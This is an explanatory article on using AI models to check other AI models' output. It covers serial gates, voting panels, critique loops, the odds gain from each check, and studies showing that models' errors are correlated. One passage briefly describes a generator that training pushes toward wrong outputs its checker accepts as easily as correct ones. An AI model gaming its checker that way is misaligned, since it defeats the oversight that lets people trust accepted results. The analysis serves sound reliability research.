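# Error propagation and coordination costs when AI models check each other's work

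## How one model checks another, and what an independent check would be worth

In model-based checking, one AI model judges another's output before a person or program relies on it. The models are mostly large language models, which produce text, code and figures in reply to written requests. Their mistakes read as smoothly as their correct answers, and they produce far more than people have time to read. A second model is cheap to run and available immediately, so engineers use one to check the first, and sometimes a third to check the second.

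How much it helps to have one model check another depends on error propagation and coordination cost. Error propagation is the way a mistake, made by either the model that did the work or the model that checked it, travels through the system to the final result. Coordination cost is the computation, time and information that a system loses when it divides work among several models and combines their results. Both are easier to judge against a best case, in which every checker errs independently of everything else.

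Throughout, the generator is the model that produces the answer, code or report, and a checker is a model that judges it.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a company has a generator write its quarterly financial report from the accounts. Revenue was $40 million last quarter and $42.8 million this quarter, a rise of 7%. But the generator counts a $2 million customer deposit as revenue, so it arrives at $44.8 million and reports growth of 12%.

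The company could set up a series of gates, which are checks that the report must pass one after another before it goes out. One checker compares the totals with the ledger, a second applies the accounting rules, and a third looks for claims in the text that no figure supports. The deposit may well pass the ledger check because the money really is in the ledger, so catching the error would depend on the second gate.

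It could instead have a panel of five judges read the same report without seeing each other's verdicts, and accept the majority's decision. If two judges notice the deposit error and three miss it, the report goes out uncorrected.

In a loop of critique and revision, a checker lists the problems it finds, the generator revises its answer, and they repeat this until the checker accepts the answer or the rounds run out. The checker can introduce new errors in this setup, because a confident but mistaken critique may lead the generator to change a correct figure.

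The last arrangement is a team or a debate. In a team, one model writes the revenue section, another writes the costs section, and a third combines the two. Any checking happens when one model uses another's figures. In a debate, one model argues for 12% and another for 7% until they agree or a judge picks a side.

Models already commonly check other models' work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. Of these teams, 74% relied on people to check the output, 52% used a model as judge, and 39% did both. In the paper's interviews, every team that used a model as judge also used human reviewers. Some had the judge score its confidence in each response, then sent the low-confidence responses to experts and inspected a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

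Software development has gone furthest in using AI to check work. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026), the company's AI reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on its platform. Over 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every proposed change.

Office workers also check one AI's answers against another's by hand. In Databox's *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a survey of just over 100 business users, the most common way to verify an AI's answer was to put the same question to a different AI. About 37% had done so in the past month, while 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported GWI research in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

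### The checker's two errors

A checker's false-accept rate, α, is the probability that it passes a wrong output. Its true-accept rate, β, is the probability that it passes a correct one. The false-alarm rate, the probability that it rejects a correct output, is therefore 1 − β. Describing a checker usefully requires both α and β, because a program that accepts everything has a perfect β of 1 but also an α of 1.

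Developers can often trade false alarms against missed errors. A reviewer with a higher threshold for commenting raises fewer false alarms but, other things equal, misses more errors. GitHub tunes its reviewer on the principle that silence is better than noise, and the reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews. We can't tell from that figure alone how many of those reviews covered sound code.

Disagreement between checkers is an imperfect stand-in for error, though anyone can see it without knowing the right answer. If two independent checkers each pass 30% of wrong reports and never reject a correct one, then both reject a wrong report 49% of the time, they split 42% of the time, and both pass it 9% of the time. With these checkers, a split proves there is an error, because neither raises false alarms. But the harm comes from the 9% of wrong reports that both checkers pass, and those produce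 no disagreement.

A checker's accuracy is also easy to confuse with its precision. Accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is what matters to someone reading an accepted report. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 reports and gets half of them right, and the checker has α = 0.3 and β = 1. All 500 correct reports pass, as do 150 of the 500 wrong ones. The checker gives 850 right verdicts, so its accuracy is 85%. But only 500 of the 650 reports it accepts are correct, so its precision is 76.9%.

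If the same checker reviews 1,000 reports from a worse generator, one that is right a tenth of the time, it passes all 100 correct reports and 270 of the 900 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 73% and precision falls much further, to 27%, only because more of the reports it reviews are wrong.

### What one check does to the odds

There is a tidier way to write this. Let p be the probability that the generator's output is correct. An output is correct and accepted with probability pβ, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)α. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

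precision = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

Dividing the first by the second instead gives the odds that an accepted output is correct:

odds after acceptance = p / (1 − p) × β / α

When the checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by β/α. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the multiplier is 1/0.3, or 3.33. The resulting odds of 3.33 to 1 are a probability of 76.9%. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calls this the verification odds law and writes β/α as Λ. It is Bayes' rule applied to the event of acceptance, so the formula is not in dispute, but the numbers put into it can be wrong.

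A checker with β equal to α multiplies the odds by one, so it contributes nothing, however plausible its comments are. If α = 0, every report the checker accepts is correct. The checker affects precision only through the ratio β/α, so β = 0.5 with α = 0.15 also gives 76.9%, but this checker rejects half of the correct reports. Once β is close to 1, any large further gain in precision has to come from a lower α.

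The α in the formula also has to be the rate at which the checker passes this generator's wrong outputs, because that rate depends on the kind of error. A rate measured on obvious errors will make the checker look better than it is at catching subtle ones. Aksu considers the extreme case, in which training or selection pushes the generator toward whatever the checker accepts. If the generator finds a kind of wrong output that passes as easily as a correct one, the multiplier falls to one, however well the checker did on ordinary outputs.

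### Several gates in a row

Aksu extends the law to k gates. If the gates are independent, each multiplies the odds by its own ratio. In the running example, every gate removes 70% of the wrong reports that reach it and none of the correct ones.

| Gates | Correct reports left | Wrong reports left | Odds | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 150 | 3.33 | 76.9% |
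| 2 | 500 | 45 | 11.1 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 500 | 13.5 | 37.0 | 97.4% |
| 4 | 500 | 4.05 | 123 | 99.2% |

Six gates would raise precision above 99.9%. The number of gates needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds, so the arrangement looks efficient.

Real checkers also raise false alarms, and those compound. In Aksu's worked example, the generator is right 55% of the time and each gate has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, for a multiplier of 4. Precision rises from 55% to 83%, 95.1%, 98.7% and 99.7% over the first four gates, and after the fifth, fewer than one in a thousand accepted outputs is wrong. But only 33% of correct outputs (0.8⁵) pass all five gates. The system must keep generating until something passes, which takes between five and six attempts on average.

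Even so, Aksu puts the total at a few dozen model calls, against about 1,400 for a majority vote among independent answers from the same generator. The 1,400 comes from a cautious inequality. A normal approximation gives a figure closer to 950, which is still far more than the gates need. These results are derived mathematically, without running a model, and show what gates would do if they were independent.

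### Panels that vote

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the classic theorem about voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its modern form. A group chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty.

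If three judges vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.441. With five judges the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with seven, 87.4%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge, and a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time.

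The same checkers give different results in a panel than in a gate. The figures below assume independent checkers with α = 0.3 and β = 0.8, and a generator that is right half the time.

| Arrangement | Wrong reports passed | Correct reports passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30% | 80% | 72.7% |
| Three gates in series | 2.7% | 51.2% | 95.0% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 89.6% | 80.6% |

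Requiring a report to pass every check in series makes accepted reports more likely to be correct, but it also discards more correct ones. A majority vote rejects fewer correct reports but accepts many more wrong ones. The choice depends on whether accepting a wrong report harms the company more than discarding a correct one.

Aksu's threshold for a gate is a multiplier above one, while the threshold for a vote is a judge who is right more than half the time. A checker that passes all correct reports and 60% of wrong ones meets the first threshold but, on wrong reports, not the second. Three such checkers in series pass 21.6% of wrong reports, while a majority vote of three passes 64.8%, more than one checker alone.

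### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The idea of building reliable systems from unreliable components goes back to John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 published in 1956. His components were simple switching elements, each with a small probability of failing. He proposed feeding the same data to three identical machines and taking the majority result. If each machine errs independently with probability η, at least two of the three err with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is far below η when η is small.

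The element that counts the votes can fail too, and von Neumann included its failures in his calculation. With machines that err 10% of the time and a vote-counter that fails 1% of the time, the combined error rate is about 3.7%. Tripling the whole arrangement again lowers it to about 1.4%, and further rounds settle just above 1%. The output can't be more reliable than the last part that handles it, which in the financial example might be the model that writes out the final version. If that model garbles one report in a hundred, earlier checks cannot bring the error rate below 1%. Von Neumann also found that once the vote-counter's failure rate reaches one sixth, repeated voting drives the output's error rate toward 50%.

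He assumed that each part fails independently of everything else, though he acknowledged that dependent failures were "a good deal more realistic". He had to deal with dependence directly in a later construction, which carries each message on a large bundle of lines. Lines that branch from a single source are always right or wrong together, so a vote among them cannot correct an error. He therefore added a component solely to shuffle the lines before the next vote.

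### Independence

Aksu's law and Condorcet's theorem both assume that checkers' errors are independent. For gates, this means that the second checker is no more likely to accept a wrong report that the first accepted than one that the first rejected. For panels, it means that one judge's mistake is no evidence that another judge is also mistaken.

Checkers that never communicate are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent as long as no voter influences another. Voters who never speak may still have heard the same misleading witness or learned the same method, and such common causes usually push their errors in the same direction. Two checkers of the financial report may have learned from much the same text, work under the same instructions and read the same extract from the accounts. If the extract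 labels the deposit as a sale, both will probably accept the label.

How often models make the same errors has to be measured, but the worst case can be calculated. If the second gate accepts exactly the wrong reports that the first one accepted, 150 of them still go out with the 500 correct ones. The company has then paid for two checks, but precision stays at 76.9% instead of rising to 91.7%, as it would if the checks were independent.

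## How often models are wrong together

Most pairs of models fall somewhere between making independent errors and making identical ones. Researchers measure the overlap in three ways, which can give very different results for the same models.

### Three measures of shared error

Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 questions. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 10, and that they pick the same wrong option on 6 of those.

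Agreement when both err is the share of jointly missed questions on which the two models give the same wrong answer, in this case 60%. Someone who checks a wrong answer by asking a second model that also errs can see a problem only if the two answers differ, because identical answers look like confirmation.

The error correlation, φ, compares the models' records of right and wrong and ignores which wrong answer each one gave. If the models err with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and both err with probability b, then

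φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Independent errors give a φ of 0, and two models that miss exactly the same questions have a φ of 1. In the example, φ is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375.

The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. For this pair it is 10%. Adding a third model could lower it, but we could not calculate by how much from the value of φ for each pair. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with an example that needs only four questions and three models (A, B and C).

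| Question | Wrong in the first pool | Wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools of three models, each model misses half the questions and each pair misses a quarter together, the rate expected if their errors were independent, so the error correlation φ is 0 for every pair. But in the first pool the number of wrong models is always even, so the three are never all wrong on the same question. In the second pool the number is always odd, and all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. Three fully independent models would all be wrong on an eighth.

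A majority vote is wrong on three questions out of four in the first pool and one out of four in the second. A low all-wrong rate means only that at least one model usually has the right answer, and the others may still outvote it.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. On Helm, two models chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time when both were wrong. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, against 12.7%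 for random choices.

Models can agree more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some models favor certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a letter preference was the largest pattern in 24 models' errors beyond overall skill, although it came mostly from one small model. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used a stricter baseline than random choice for three models that read images as well as text. Shuffling answers across questions, which breaks any link between an answer and its question, gave 26–27% agreement, compared with an actual rate of 64–74%. Letter preferences therefore explain little of the agreement, though tempting options could still explain a good deal of it.

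Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models most often agree when both are wrong. On Helm, sharing a developer adds only 2.2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and accuracy matters more. Their regression estimates that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74% of their joint errors, compared with 60% for an average pair. On Hugging Face, a shared developer adds 6.6 points and a shared base architecture 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy adds 5. A company that buys its checker from a different developer should therefore expect a modest benefit, which it may lose if it also moves to more accurate models. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

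These shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, this judge marked wrong answers as correct wherever it had made the same mistake. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

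### When every model is wrong

Chen measured the all-wrong rate on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Two common ways of combining models are majority voting and routing, which sends each question to the model predicted to do best. Both always return an answer that some model in the pool gave, so neither can be right when every model is wrong, and their accuracy can't exceed one minus the all-wrong rate. A loop of critique and revision can exceed this limit, because the models may arrive at an answer that none of them gave at first.

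On 17 of 330 questions (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong, so no vote or router could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time.

Chen compared the observed rate at which all the models were wrong, 0.052, with a rate predicted from the correlations between every pair of models. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden score on each question, drawn from a bell curve, and answers wrongly when the score falls below a cutoff. The predicted rate was 0.023, less than half the observed one. Chen attributes the gap to questions that make all the models fail together, an effect that pairwise correlations can't fully capture.

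Suppose, using invented numbers, that every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong and has an independent 10% chance of error on each of the others. Each model is then wrong 14.5% of the time, and φ for any pair is a moderate 0.31. Two models are both wrong on 5.95% of questions, five are all wrong on 5.001%, and adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%. If the errors were fully independent, five models of this accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than one question in 10,000.

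The evidence for the gap is thin, since it rests on 17 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The excess over the prediction is about nine questions, so a few faulty answer keys could account for much of it. In a test on competitive programming, Chen guarded against such errors by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed the same 5 of the 63 problems, which was again more than the pairwise correlations predicted, but five is also a small number.

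The form of the question also matters. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, normally multiple-choice. For each of the 130 questions tested in that form, at least one of 52 models chose the correct answer. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%) that had a complete set of graded answers. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice version probably explain much of the difference. With four options, 18 models guessing independently would all miss a question only 0.6% of the time, so a multiple-choice test can hide questions that no model can answer without guessing.

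The size of the effect depends on how strictly the answers are graded. Chen used a panel of five models as judges. If one judge's approval is enough to count an answer as correct, the share of questions that every model gets wrong falls to 3.8%, which is still above the multiple-choice result. If all five must approve, it rises to 24.1%. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably understate how often a whole pool fails on free-form work such as financial reports and computer code.

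### Errors that the generator and checker share

In a pipeline, the checker reads the generator's output instead of answering the question independently. The cheapest arrangement uses the same model for both jobs.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct a mistake more readily when it appears to be someone else's. The test places an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and records how often the model still reaches the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

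blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its error recovery rate falls when the errors are in its own replies instead of users' messages. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without long written reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model. With a blind spot of 64.5%, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only 28.4% of the same errors in its own replies.

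This suggests handing the work to a fresh copy of the model as though someone else had written it. But Tsui planted these errors, many of them in tasks the models could easily do. When Tsui presented models' own errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A checker that caught 10.8% of wrong outputs would have a false-accept rate of 0.892. Even if it never raised a false alarm, it would multiply the odds that an accepted answer is correct by just 1.12. A model explicitly told to look for errors might do better.

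Using a different model as the checker helps less as the generator improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If the generator were right half the time and the checker passed every correct answer, that increase would lower the share of accepted answers that are correct from 76% to 55%.

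The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so weak and strong generators were compared on the same problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model may miss a case early and then reason consistently, so its wrong answer looks sound. The same pattern appeared with a larger checker and with models that reason at length. In the financial report, a total that doesn't add up would be an obvious mistake. The misclassified deposit is harder to catch because every later figure is consistent with it.

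Checkers rejected more correct answers on harder problems. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their own solutions are more often wrong when the problem is hard. Zhou and colleagues found that the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms they examined on hard problems. Difficulty was not consistently linked to the share of wrong answers that checkers caught.

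### What two checkers both accept

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation. If two checkers have false-accept rates α₁ and α₂, and φ is the correlation between their errors on wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs that both accept is

α₁α₂ + φ √(α₁(1 − α₁) × α₂(1 − α₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to the company's 500 correct and 500 wrong reports, with two gates that pass every correct report.

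| α of each gate | φ | Wrong reports passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 45 | 91.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 72 | 87.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 83 | 85.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 49 | 91.1% |

The two nonzero values of φ come from the paper's comparison of model families. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge fixed claims as true or false. They took the verdicts from the models' text answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, φ averaged 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, that share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. As the table suggests, a more accurate checker can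 help more than a less correlated one.

Probes reduced shared error compared with text answers. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was 13.3% with text answers and 9.1% with the first type of probe. Almost all of this reduction came from the probes being more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

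Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two opposite claims, that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and anyone can see this without doing the arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. But if they both accept that 61 is more than 72 and reject the opposite, they share an error that this method can't detect, because their answers are consistent. The same is true of two checkers that accept growth of 12% in the financial report and reject growth of 7%.

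Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone cannot reveal these consistent errors, because the models would give the same verdicts if they were right. After the adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers, depending on the dataset. A checker trained to be consistent would produce fewer contradictions, even if it shared just as many errors. These tests used fixed claims, but errors may overlap more when a checker reads another model's writing.

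### Three judges with different errors

Other evidence suggests that models mostly make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had models decide whether long AI-written research reports and records of AI coding sessions met specific written requirements. The errors of Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. The researchers conclude that errors depend more on which model is judging than on how difficult the requirement is.

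That figure and the much higher 60% on Helm measure different things. The Helm figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a yes-or-no requirement, two wrong verdicts always match, so the same measure would be 100%.

Peng and colleagues don't define overlap, so any estimate of φ depends on what they meant by it. The three judges' scores imply error rates of about 7% on research and 13% on coding, on a scale that gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements. If overlap means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either one makes, independent errors at those rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The reported overlaps are three to four times as large, which corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.22 on research and 0.24 on coding. This is similar to the average φ of 0.25 for text answers in Gorbett and colleagues' study. If overlap instead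 means the share of one judge's errors that another also makes, φ is nearer 0.09, and the judges' errors are much closer to independent.

Differences in the judges' strictness also reduce the overlap in their errors. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge errs mostly by rejecting good work and a lenient one by accepting bad work, so their errors fall on different items. When judges decide whether work passes, how often two of them accept the same bad work matters more than their overall overlap, which doesn't measure this separately.

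The labels were unusually clean. The researchers removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, had two groups of people label the rest independently, and settled each disagreement by rechecking the evidence. Careful labeling tends to reduce the apparent overlap between judges' errors. Two flawless judges would both be marked wrong on every mislabeled item, so their φ would be 1.

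### Why models err together

Faulty labels could explain part of the high rates of shared error reported elsewhere. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on several well-known tests, mislabeled or badly written questions outnumbered the errors that leading models were reported to make. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced answer-key errors that later tests had copied from earlier ones. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", and good models will tend to give the same answers to those questions. This may be one reason more accurate models agreed more in Kim and colleagues' data.

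Labeling errors can't fully explain why models are wrong together, however. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Gorbett and colleagues also found a φ of 0.28 between text answers on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labeling errors.

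Variation in question difficulty is a stronger candidate explanation. Suppose two models err independently on each question, but half the questions are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 45% rate. Over the whole set, the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.21, even though neither model's mistake makes the other's more likely on any single question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalyzed data from Helm and Hugging Face and found that much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared once the baseline allowed for differences in difficulty. By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored leading models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after adjusting for difficulty.

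Even if difficulty explained all the shared errors, the wrong reports would still go out, but the remedy would be different. When errors come from difficulty, a checker from another model family will struggle with the same items, which fits the small benefit that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

Shared training data is the most familiar explanation for correlated errors and the hardest to test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. The paper suggests overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes. But the errors would correlate even without these, because if an event with a 30% chance happens, every well-informed forecaster who said 30% makes the same error.

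The clearest causal evidence is about the narrower problem of models overlooking their own mistakes. Tsui found that common fine-tuning datasets contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct an error. Further training on 5,306 such examples reduced this blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training, so the models evidently already had the knowledge to correct many of the planted errors. Neither method would give a model knowledge it lacks, and a second model trained on the same sources may lack it too.

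## Panels of judges and the plateau in votes

When judges tend to make the same mistakes, a vote among them carries less information than a vote among the same number of independent judges. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much less.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Give each judge a score of 1 when its verdict on an item is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the judge errs with probability e, this score has variance v = e(1 − e). Now take the average score of k judges, all with the same error rate and with the same error correlation φ between every pair. The variance of their sum is k individual variances of v, plus a covariance of φv for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides this by k²:

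variance of the average = (kv + k(k − 1)φv) / k² = v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the real panel's:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for surveys in which people from one neighborhood give similar answers. A panel of k judges is worth k independent votes when φ = 0 and one vote when φ = 1. For values of φ in between, the number levels off at 1/φ as the panel grows.

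| Judges | Votes if φ = 0.391 | Votes if φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 4.44 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5 |

The first value of φ comes from the nine-judge study described below. At that correlation, going from five judges to nine adds less than a quarter of a vote. Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about as much as nine with a correlation of 0.391.

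### Why the number doesn't fix accuracy

The formula describes how much a panel's average varies, not how often its majority is right. It counts both of Chen's three-model pools as three full votes, although the majority was wrong three times as often in one pool as in the other.

The same thing can happen with more realistic correlations. Suppose nine judges each err 30% of the time and φ is 0.40, which makes them worth 2.14 votes. In one such panel, all nine give the same verdict on a random 40% of items and vote independently on the rest. The majority is then right 82% of the time. In another panel, half the items are easy, with a 1% error rate, and half are hard, with a 59% error rate, and the judges err independently on each item. That majority is right only 64% of the time, worse than a single judge's 70%, because most votes on the hard items are wrong.

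A low effective number of votes is therefore a sign that extra judges add little. Measuring the panel's accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with known answers.

### Nine judges on three datasets

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this for nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The items came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labeled each item. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose the better of two explanations for a short story. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those with low, medium and high human disagreement, and counted the most common human label as correct.

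Kohli also used a simulation to estimate how accurate the panel would have been if its judges had erred independently. The simulation kept each judge's pattern of mistakes, such as a tendency to report contradictions where there were none, but drew each judge's vote separately.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel majority | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
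| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |

The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges. The panel matched the best judge on MNLI and did worse than that judge on the other two datasets. On MNLI, it beat the average judge, whose accuracy was 67.5%. But someone with enough labeled examples to identify the best judge would have done at least about as well using that judge alone, with a ninth as many calls.

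Some judges lowered the panel's accuracy. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the majority vote on MNLI slightly more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 votes, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven.

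All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 290 of those labels (90.9%) were right. If judges of this quality made independent errors, they would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Agreement is still informative, since the odds that the majority is right rise from 2.6 to 1 over all items to 10 to 1 when the panel is unanimous. But a company that skips human review whenever nine judges agree should expect, on material like this, errors in about one in eleven of the items it doesn't review.

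Kohli attributes little of the gap to some items being harder than others. The simulation gave each judge separate error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and this accounted for only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. Using ten groups instead of three accounted for 13.5%. But grouping by human disagreement would miss items that are easy for people and hard for models, so the gap shows that the judges fail together without showing why.

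### Ambiguous labels and older judges

One objection is that many of these items have no clear right answer. If 49 people choose one label and 48 choose another, the second label is defensible, but the study counts nine models that all choose it as making nine shared errors. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. Across all 51, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

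Kohli's human comparison gives a rough idea of how much ambiguity matters. For each item, Kohli drew ten of the 100 human labels at random, and these were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes depending on the dataset. The draws were independent, so only the items themselves could have made their "errors" coincide. Ambiguity alone can therefore cut ten votes to about five, but it doesn't readily explain a fall to about two.

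Two further checks support this finding. The nine judges were worth 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. The judges were worth 1.99 votes there, and the majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best judge was right 95.5% of the time. The first check is small, and a few errors in the answer key could noticeably raise the correlation on the second.

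A better answer to the objection is to stop treating one label as correct. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures how closely a panel's votes reproduce the full spread of human opinion. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, a perfect panel would split the same way. A small random sample of people would also miss the true split, with an expected squared error inversely proportional to the number of people, so a panel's error can be expressed as the number of people who would do equally well. On the same three sources of items, the votes of 32 models were as close to the human split as those of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues project that doubling the panel to 64 would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 of a person.

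The 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes by Kohli's scoring method. Kohli's nine judges were worth more on every dataset, because the average correlation was higher in the larger panel, at roughly 0.43 to 0.49. Li and colleagues also show that the count depends on what it is used for. A measure of how varied the judges' errors are gave counts of 4.2 to 6.5 for the same panels, but more varied errors do not guarantee a more accurate average.

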